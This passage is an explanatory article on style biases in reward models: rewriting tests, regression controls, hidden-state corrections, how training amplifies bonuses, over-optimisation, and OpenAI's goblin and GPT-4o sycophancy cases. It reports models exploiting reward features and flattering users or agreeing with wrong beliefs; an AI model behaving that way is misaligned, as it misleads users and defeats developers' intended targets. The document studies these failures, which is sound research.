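*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step so that the policy can't adapt to one fixed list, but this can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts. A developer can also score responses with a judge or trained scorer that never sees the rubric, then read the responses where its scores and the rubric's disagree. Either the scorer or the rubric may be wrong, but these responses may reveal a missing criterion.

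## How can one tell whether a preference for a style is a bias?

In the bread example, bullet points raised the yeast response's score by 0.7. Whether that is a bias depends on what the developer wants from a response and on which responses the reward model has to score.

A feature is spurious if changing it, while everything else about the response stays the same, makes no difference to the intended target. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on both the target and the set of texts. If the target is an explanation that a hurried help-desk customer can skim, bullet points help, so they aren't spurious. If a voice assistant reads the same answers aloud, listeners can't tell whether the text had bullet points, so rewarding them means rewarding a spurious feature. Even for the help-desk target, bullet points help only in some texts. They make the steps for resetting a router easier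 to skim, but they do nothing for an answer like "Yes, until six on weekdays."

A feature can also be relevant to the target and still add too much to the score. Suppose the help-desk developer compares many bulleted answers with prose versions and prefers the bullets 60% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that justifies a bonus of about 0.4, so the remaining 0.3 of the 0.7 bonus is style bias. Many developers couldn't put a number on what they want, but they can still check whether the bonus ever lifts a worse answer above a better one. This is easiest when answers are either right or wrong.

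### Five explanations for the same bonus

One pair of scores could be a fluke, so the developer should start by rewriting a few hundred answers and averaging the change in score. If the average bonus is also 0.7, it could have at least five causes, which call for different remedies.

The developer may have wanted the model to prefer that style. Evidence of this comes from the labelling instructions, the rubric or the developer's own choices between rewritten pairs, and no measurement of the network can replace it. If the instructions asked for answers that are easy to skim, the only open question is whether a preference of 0.7 is too strong.

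The labellers may have wanted the style when the developer didn't. To find out, the developer can show the rewritten pairs to the same kind of labellers, with the original instructions and time limit. If they choose the bullets about two times in three, the reward model has learned their preference accurately, and the developer needs different labels.

If the labellers instead split evenly on the rewritten pairs, the better-informed responses in the training pairs may have happened to use bullet points. The developer can train a second reward model using only pairs in which both responses have the same layout. If the bonus disappears, it came from the pairs that differed in layout.

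If the bonus remains, the starting model is a more likely source. The developer can check this by training several reward models on the same pairs, each starting from a different language model.

Finally, the reward model may give the bonus only to texts unlike those in its training pairs. Rewritten answers can be unlike them, since few chatbots would split a single sentence into three bullets. If the bonus is 0.7 for sentences split this way and 0.05 for the policy's ordinary answers, it will matter little unless the policy starts to split sentences too.

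More than one explanation can be true at once. If a style earns a bonus of 0.7, 0.4 could come from labellers wanting that style and 0.3 from its correlation with quality.

### Rewriting the response

Most of these checks begin by changing an answer's layout but not its content, then comparing the scores. RM-Bench, a benchmark published in 2025, does something similar with right and wrong answers. It includes each answer in three levels of style, so the right answer can be plainer than the wrong one, equally styled or fancier.

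If style had no effect on the scores, a reward model would be about equally accurate whether the right answer was fancier or plainer than the wrong one. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3. It scored the right answer higher 88.4% of the time when that answer was fancier, 75.7% when the styles matched and 49.8% when the right answer was plainer. INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, was more accurate overall, but its accuracy fell by about as much, from 92.8% when the right answer was fancier to 52.4% when it was plainer. For a developer who puts correctness first, this is strong evidence of a bias, whichever explanation is correct, though it doesn't show that style should earn no bonus.

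It is hard to change an answer's style without also changing its content. A prose answer may say that dough rises because it traps gas, and rewriting it as three bullets can easily lose the "because". If the bulleted version then scores lower, the lower score may be a fair penalty for a worse explanation.

A rewritten text can also carry traces of the model that rewrote it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, therefore rewrite responses in both directions for several features and separately estimate the effect that the rewrites share. Suppose bullet points add 0.7 to the score, but any rewriting lowers it by 0.2. Turning prose into bullets then raises the score by 0.5, while turning bullets into prose lowers it by 0.9. The average size of the two changes is 0.7, because the effect of rewriting cancels out.

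Developers can also fine-tune a reward model on counterfactuals, which pair a response with a rewritten version that differs in one feature. Liu and colleagues cite *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj and colleagues, as an example.

Looking for correlations in the training data takes less work than rewriting, but it can't show whether the network uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) demonstrated this in *UNMASK* with classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. In the training data, for example, the word "never" is more common in contradictions. The researchers had a language model remove such features while changing as little else as possible. A program confirmed that the feature was gone, and a second language model checked that the meaning had stayed the same.

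BERT's predictions depended on nine of the ten features tested, while RoBERTa's depended on only six, even though the two classifiers had the same training data. Ravuru and Srivastava also looked for correlations in RewardBench 2, but didn't carry out the editing step on a reward model. By the same reasoning, a high win rate for bulleted responses is a reason to suspect a bias toward bullets, but only changing the bullets shows whether the scores depend on them.

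### Regression with style controls

A developer may prefer to study responses that people actually compared. A regression can then estimate how much each feature adds to the score when the others stay the same:

$$r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B) = \beta_1\,\Delta\text{bullets} + \beta_2\,\Delta\text{length} + \beta_3\,\Delta\text{accuracy} + \dots$$

Each $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses in that feature. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, uses a related method called style control. It adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks chatbots, so that a chatbot gets less credit for votes that the style of its responses can explain. This method measures voters' preferences, so measuring a reward model's preferences requires using its scores instead of the votes.

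*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used regression to separate wanted features from unwanted ones. The researchers compared two OpenAssistant reward models, both based on DeBERTa, a small language model. OpenAssistant trained the earlier one on three datasets for tasks such as summarising, and added HH-RLHF for the later one. GPT-4 Turbo marked each response in HH-RLHF for 19 features. The researchers treated helpfulness and harmlessness as targets and the other 17, including eloquence and a positive tone, as "spoilers".

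The earlier reward model scored a harmless response 0.85 lower than a harmful one with the same other features, while the later model scored the harmless response 2.09 higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. HH-RLHF therefore probably didn't create the reward for eloquence, which may have come from the earlier datasets or from DeBERTa itself.

Whether 0.81 reflects a bias depends on the target. Revel and colleagues class eloquence as a spoiler, but elsewhere they list it among the desirable traits that the reward model learned to favour, and either description could be right.

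The estimates also depend on how well the regression measures quality. GPT-4 Turbo gave only yes-or-no labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in 73% of pairs these labels did not favor either response. If eloquent answers are also slightly more helpful in a way that the labels miss, the estimated effect of eloquence includes that difference in helpfulness.

In the bullet-point case, suppose that bulleted answers are better informed, which adds 0.3 to their scores, and that the layout itself adds 0.4. A regression with no measure of quality would estimate the layout's effect at 0.7. A regression can also understate the layout's effect. If bullet points make an answer clearer and the regression includes a term for clarity, the bullets may appear to add nothing.

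Revel and colleagues also ran a rewriting test on a random 1% of the pairs, and its results didn't fully match the regression. Only changes in tone had a statistically significant effect. When rewriting made the chosen response less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected response rose by 13%. Changes in eloquence had no detectable effect, perhaps because the test was too small or because part of the 0.81 was due to something that usually accompanies eloquence.

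Pooling responses to different prompts can also make a correction for length look more effective than it is. Fein and colleagues tested a correction by Huang and colleagues that estimates the relationship between length and score across all prompts, then subtracts it. With 64 answers to each of 512 prompts, the correction cut the average strength of the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the average strength was 0.10 without the correction and 0.12 with it. The second result is more relevant because reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection both compare answers to the same prompt.

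### Long answers and hedged answers

Fein and colleagues also ran their own rewriting tests on five reward models. Three were from Skywork's second generation, one was from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and one was an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa.

To test length, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve school maths problems many times. For each problem they took one right solution and one wrong one. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same language model then expanded the right solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right solution above the wrong one, before and after a correction explained in the next part of this section.

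| Reward model | Short right solution | Long right solution | Short, corrected | Long, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

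The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing when the solutions were of similar length. It looked accurate when the right solution was much longer, but only because it favored longer solutions. The newer models instead penalized length. When the right solution was expanded, the Ai2 model's score for it fell below the score for the wrong one on at least a quarter of the problems. Fein and colleagues think this may be an overcorrection, because the developers had curated their data to avoid rewarding length.

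The researchers' standard is that length should not affect the reward when correctness is fixed. Many developers would disagree. The researchers asked for a "much more verbose" version of each solution, and a developer who values brevity, as StepFun does, would want that version to score lower. The accuracy figures measure only how often padding makes a right solution lose to a wrong one, which is harder to defend. Even if a developer wants a penalty on padding, the penalty becomes a bias where it outweighs correctness, assuming the developer cares more about correctness.

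Even then, the problem may be that the reward model is bad at finding mistakes, not that the penalty is too large. Suppose padding lowers a score by 0.5, as the developer wants, but the reward model barely detects the mistake in the wrong solution and gives the right one a lead of only 0.3 before the penalty. The padded right solution then scores 0.2 lower than the wrong one. If the reward model were better at finding mistakes, it could keep the same penalty and still score the right solution higher.

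The length penalty also depends on the texts. On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, though those figures pool different prompts and the longer responses may have been better. Fein and colleagues also sampled 64 solutions to each maths problem from a small Llama model. Among solutions to the same problem, the newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length. The evidence is clear only for a penalty on solutions that another model had padded on request, so saying that these models "penalise length" is too broad.

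Expressions of doubt had a more consistent effect. The researchers took questions from four datasets and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When they added the phrase only to the right answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the others.

A small penalty for hedging a right answer is reasonable, since needless doubt makes the answer less useful. Fein and colleagues allow for this in their ideal order, which from best to worst is a direct right answer, a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. The reward models often scored direct wrong answers above hedged right ones, and usually above hedged wrong ones too. On maths questions, Skywork's Llama-based model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version less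 than 1% of the time. The Ai2 model was an exception on one dataset of factual questions, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

A preference for the order of answer options is easier to judge. When a maths question listed several options, the DeBERTa model was 37 points more accurate if the right option came last than if it came first. The newer models were 4 to 24 points more accurate when it came first. It's hard to think of a target for which the order should matter, so nearly any developer would call this preference a bias.

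Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer the writing of particular language models. They measured how likely each of ten language models was to write each of 4,800 responses, and compared that likelihood with the median for the other nine. A response that is unusually likely under Qwen, for instance, counts as Qwen-like. This relative likelihood correlated weakly with the reward, at about 0.1 on average, but the correlations for individual language models ranged from −0.23 to 0.37.

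All five reward models gave higher scores to responses typical of Qwen2.5 7B. This is weaker evidence of a style bias than the other tests provide, because the comparison didn't hold content fixed. These responses may have scored higher because they were better.

### Reading and editing the hidden state

Researchers can also look for a preference in the hidden state behind the score and try to remove it. For bullet points, they would average the hidden states of many bulleted answers and subtract the average for the prose versions. Call the result $D$, and let $p$ be the same vector scaled to length 1. The correction that Fein and colleagues use removes the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along $p$:

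$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Before the correction, the bulleted answers score $w \cdot D$ higher on average, where $w$ is the final row of weights. Afterwards, the average difference is $w \cdot (D - (p \cdot D)\,p)$, which is zero because $D$ lies entirely along $p$. The correction therefore cancels the average bonus on these examples whether that bonus was a bias or what the developer wanted. An experiment can show whether the correction works on other texts and what else it removes.

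Correcting for length closed most of the gap between short and long solutions, as the corrected columns in the table above show. The DeBERTa model was left with about 46% accuracy on both, because its preference for length had hidden an inability to recognise correct maths. The correction for hedging worked best, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 22.6 points to about zero. Correcting for answer order had mixed results. On the maths questions, the gap between first and last place fell from 37 to 9 points for the DeBERTa model, but only from 24 to 19 for Skywork's Llama-based model.

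These corrections had little effect on general accuracy. The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the hedging correction didn't change it.

A direction in the hidden state can also carry useful information. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the reward models' preference for higher confidence correlated with getting the question right. Removing the directions for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8B Qwen-based model, but the same correction at the same strength lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama-based model.

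The method failed for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues chose questions that a reward model got right, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The five models favoured the wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced helpful agreement as well. On one dataset, the rate at which Skywork's 8B Qwen-based model accepted wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that it would otherwise get wrong, the rate at which it accepted the user's right answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The hidden state seems to represent agreement in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong, so a correction along one direction can't remove harmful agreement and keep helpful agreement. The researchers expect the same difficulty with preferences for particular models' writing, which are mixed up with content.

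Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons instead. They look for neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words repeated from the prompt, and set each one to its median value. The table compares this method on RM-Bench with two length corrections, using the FsfairX reward model.

| Correction | Accuracy when the right answer is fancier | Accuracy when the right answer is plainer |
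|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Huang and colleagues' length correction | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neuron editing | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues say their method avoids the trade-off between the two columns. For this reward model, it did so by changing almost nothing, although it slightly helped another reward model. The correction by Huang and colleagues turned a preference for fancier answers into a preference for plainer ones. Overall accuracy was 71.3% both before and after that correction, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the reversal.

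Hidden states can also reveal preferences that nobody thought to test. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to break down the hidden states of a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, then searched for the features with the largest effect on the score. Web links and saying "I don't know" lowered the score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the score.

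Finding such a feature doesn't explain where the preference came from. A reader of the post counted links in the training data and found 940 pairs where only the rejected response had one and 199 where only the chosen response did. The response with a link won about 17% of these pairs, which is enough for a penalty of about 1.6 by the log-odds rule. Labellers may have disliked links, or the responses with links may have been worse for some other reason, such as fake addresses. Riggs suspected that the bonus for "Thank you. No problem!" had a different source. The assistant had probably never written anything like it in the data, so the bonus may appear only on unfamiliar texts.

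Another reader asked whether one could find the same preferences by examining and editing high-scoring responses. Riggs replied that the features also show what else an edit has changed, for example when shortening an answer removes the full stop at the end.

### Pairs in which people chose the plainer answer

Liu and colleagues built a test from Chatbot Arena votes without rewriting any responses. They kept 1,000 pairs in which the voter chose the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five public reward models agreed with the voters on 20% to 51% of these pairs, with an average of 33%.

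The method changes only the final row of weights and covers seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery. For a new set of responses, it measures how strongly the scores vary with each feature and how much each correction would change the scores, then applies the corrections that matter most. It uses the responses but not the votes.

This raised average agreement to 51%, while the better of two retraining methods reached 38%. A single correction picked for this dataset gained 16 points, compared with 10 for one picked in advance for each reward model.

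The low scores before correction partly reflect how the researchers selected the pairs. Suppose people choose the bulleted version of equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that has learned this exactly will always score the bulleted version higher. If a researcher keeps only the pairs in which people chose prose, the reward model gets every one of them wrong. Tossing a coin would score 50%, about the average for the corrected reward models, and always picking the shorter answer would score 100%.

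Liu and colleagues guard against that last possibility by limiting how much each correction may reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. Their method also raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on the RM-Bench pairs whose right answer is written in a plainer style than the wrong one. Results on the Arena pairs alone can't show whether a reward model has stopped overvaluing length or started to undervalue it.

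A more balanced test would also include the pairs in which the longer or more formatted response won, so that the developer could compare the reward model's preference with the voters'. If the model's scores imply that bulleted answers should win 75% of the time and people chose them 60% of the time, the model's bonus for bullets exceeds the voters' by about 0.7 on the Bradley–Terry scale. This difference is a bias only if the developer wants the reward model to match Arena voters.

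## What happens to a style preference when a model is trained on the reward?

A policy trained on a reward model may not match voters' 60–40 split in favor of bullet points, even if the reward model's bonus of 0.4 for bullets matches it exactly. The policy could use bullets in a quarter of its answers or in nearly all of them, depending on how often it used them before training and how far the developer lets training change it.

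### The formula for the trained policy

Developers rarely train a policy to maximise the reward alone, because it might then drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the policy as it was before this stage of training:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

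The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses the policy writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy seldom writes. The developer chooses $\beta$, which sets the price of that divergence. The policy that maximises this objective is:

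$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Solving the formula for $r$ gives the implicit reward in DPO, plus a constant for each prompt. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$ and shows what training does to their odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

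Suppose the reference policy uses a style in 20% of its responses, so the odds are 1 to 4, and the style adds 0.4 to the reward. The table shows what the formula predicts for different values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Odds of the style multiplied by | Share of responses with the style after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 93% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 99.9% |

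At $\beta = 0.1$, a 60–40 split among labellers has become near uniformity, with the model using the style 93% of the time. To match the labellers' split, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.22, or 1 if the reference policy had used the style half the time. The labellers compared two responses at a time, and nobody asked them how often an assistant should write in that style.

The 93% figure assumes that the style earns 0.4 on every prompt and that responses with and without it are otherwise equally good. If every plain response earned an extra 0.4 for being better informed, the style would stay at 20%. The figure also assumes that training reaches the best policy, whereas real runs stop after a limited number of steps. Finally, the reference policy must already use the style sometimes. If it did so in 0.1% of responses, the same bonus would raise the share to only about 5%.

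The scale of the scores matters too. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that number. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies.

Some training algorithms also rescale the reward. The one Z.ai used for GLM-5 divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of responses. Suppose 20% of a group have the style and all the responses would otherwise get the same reward. The styled ones then score two standard deviations above the group's average whether the bonus for the style is 0.4 or 0.04, so a tiny preference can push the policy as hard as a large one.

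Real policies do sometimes amplify a style, as some did with lists in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues.

### When does agreement with the user grow?

Real bonuses vary from one response to the next. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, allow for this and work out when training makes a policy agree more often with a user who is wrong. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.)

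Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and each of the reference policy's responses either agrees with it or corrects it. Let $m_{\text{agree}}$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses that agree, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ the average over those that correct. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_{\text{agree}}/m_{\text{correct}}$, so agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $m_{\text{correct}}$.

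If $\beta$ is large, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards. If $\beta$ is small, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring responses, so the group with the lower average can become more common. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 5% of corrections score 2 and the rest score 0. Agreeing responses then average 1 and corrections average 0.1. If half the responses agree before training, 67% agree afterward at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, fewer than 0.1% do, because the policy has learned to write the few corrections that score 2.

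Similarly, as n grows in best-of-n selection, the selected response depends more on which kind is common among the very highest-scoring responses.

Shapira and colleagues note that amplification practically disappears if the reference policy almost always gives the same kind of answer, but this is true only while the multiplier is modest. If a policy agrees with a false belief 1% of the time, the multiplier of 55 from the style example raises this to 36%.

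They also trace the reward for agreement back to the labels. Only pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting response can show which kind labellers prefer. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average reward is higher for agreement than for correction exactly when the average log-odds of the agreeing response winning these pairs are positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections.

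The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses written to support the user scored higher on average.

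This measurement predicted the direction of change under best-of-n selection with a different language model. As n grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model had favoured it and less common on the others. The researchers also found that a public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model it started from. This is weaker evidence, because they did not train that model themselves using the reward models they had measured.

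These reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, so optimising for their scores should often reduce sycophancy. The 30% to 40% may also partly reflect a preference for style, because the instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more confident text, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that labels favour agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may share the mistake. They haven't tested this. They also derive the smallest penalty that would keep agreement at its original level:

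$$\lambda = \beta \ln \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

If agreement earns a flat 0.4, the penalty is 0.4, whatever $\beta$ is. If $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the larger, no penalty is needed. In practice, a developer would need a program or model that reliably detects agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Over-optimisation

The calculations so far have taken the reward as given. But a reward model that scores the reference policy's responses accurately can become inaccurate as training changes the policy's responses. For example, labellers may have preferred answers with three headings to answers with none, and the reward model may have learned that more headings are better. This error matters only once the policy starts writing answers with twelve headings.

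Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a "gold" reward model in the role of the intended target. They optimised policies against other, imperfect reward models and tracked both scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. The imperfect model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

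$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, after which further training makes the responses worse by the gold standard.

Larger policies scored better overall and gained less from the training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance as those of smaller ones. In this setup, a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance, so it worked rather like stopping early. The gold standard was itself a reward model, however, so the experiment can't show where human ratings would have peaked.

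*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, the curve also fitted well. Smaller models, and models that training kept closer to the reference policy, relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the objective did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

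*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak must also depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from, and examines how far a developer should let the policy move given that number. A value of $\beta$ copied from another project may therefore let the policy move too far or not far enough.

### Goblins

Developers seldom explain in public how a particular style got into a product, but OpenAI has done so twice.

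OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, its use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of other ChatGPT responses.

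OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher. This doesn't show that the words themselves raised the scores, since outputs containing them may have been more playful in other ways. The percentage is a share of datasets, so it also doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

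OpenAI wanted playfulness, so rewarding it was not a bias, but the company had not meant to reward one kind of metaphor so heavily. One goblin metaphor could be charming. The problem was repetition across many responses, which a reward can't detect when it scores each response on its own.

The habit also appeared in conversations without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The formula for the optimal policy can't explain this, because it treats each prompt separately, so a reward that applies only under the Nerdy instructions would change only the responses given under them. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change its responses to others.

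The preference could also spread to later models, because developers often use a model's own outputs as examples for instruction tuning. Some of the rewarded outputs contained creature words, and OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5. The data also contained too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

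OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against creature words to its coding tool, Codex. Because OpenAI made several changes, we can't tell from its account how much each route contributed. The account does show that removing a reward may not be enough if the style is already in the next model's training data.

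### The thumbs-up button

In the other case, users had expressed the preference themselves. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

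Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

A small change in how a developer combines two rewards can determine whether training reduces or increases flattery, even if neither reward model changes. In an invented example, the primary reward subtracts 0.2 for flattery and the reward from users' ratings adds 0.6. If the ratings have a weight of 10%, flattery lowers the combined reward by $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. If they have a weight of 30%, flattery raises it by $0.3 \times 0.6 - 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference policy that flatters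 in 20% of its responses, the first mixture lowers that share to 7% and the second raises it to 27%.

Thumbs-up ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the preference for agreement to be strongest in that case.

OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company had told testers to focus on tone and style but hadn't explicitly asked them about sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". In A/B tests, which show different versions to different users, people responded well to the update, which persuaded OpenAI to launch it. But those tests probably measured much the same short-term approval that the new reward had encouraged, so they were a poor way to discover that the reward had encouraged it too much.

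The update arguably succeeded at satisfying users' immediate preferences, but OpenAI decided that these weren't the target and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Correcting one bias at a time

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when a developer penalises an unwanted style, in this case length. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with one of Skywork's reward models and subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They did four training runs with each penalty.

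The researchers then tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer choices. On TriviaQA, each policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
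| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the responses, as intended. At the higher setting, the policy also became less accurate on TriviaQA and more confident, and its confidence predicted its accuracy less well. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen no problem. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the reward model alone wasn't responsible.

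Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another feature that the reward model favours. They argue that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because these make answers longer. Reward models also already tend to score confident answers higher, as Fein and colleagues found.

The change in confidence was small, however. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the penalty of 8. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence for only 4. A shift towards confident wording doesn't obviously explain the drop in accuracy, so the penalty may also have damaged the policy more generally in a way that didn't show up in its MMLU score.

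### Why a fixed test can miss the problem

Reward model benchmarks use responses collected in advance, but the side effects of a correction depend on how features occur together in the responses that the policy itself writes.

Suppose a developer adds a penalty of 0.01 per word, with $\beta$ at 0.1. One policy hedges half of its answers by adding a 20-word sentence. Each hedge now lowers the reward by 0.2, which divides the odds of hedging by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the policy hedges only 12% of the time after training. Another policy also hedges half of its answers, but by replacing "is" with "may be", which adds almost no words, so it still hedges about half the time after training. Both cases use the same reward model, penalty and benchmark, so the benchmark score must be the same too.

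The proof in *Reward Bias Substitution* generalises this idea. In the simple setting that it uses, where the features follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of them, adding a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of length changes the average of any other feature $j$ by:

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\text{length},\, j)$$

The covariance is positive if the reference policy's longer responses have more of the feature. Lamparth and colleagues construct four reference policies with different covariances and apply the same correction to each. It succeeds cleanly with the first. With the second, it improves the responses but also changes an unwanted feature. With the third, it replaces one bias with another and doesn't improve the responses, and with the fourth, it makes them worse. All four cases have identical scores on the fixed test. Even knowing the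 true quality of every test response wouldn't help tell them apart, because the missing information is about responses outside the test.

Benchmarks that only check the order of scores also miss changes in their scale. If a correction halves every score, the order stays the same, but the policy trains as if $\beta$ had doubled. In the first example, the style would then appear in 65% of responses instead of 93%. That looks like progress against the bias, but the correction has also halved the reward for accuracy.

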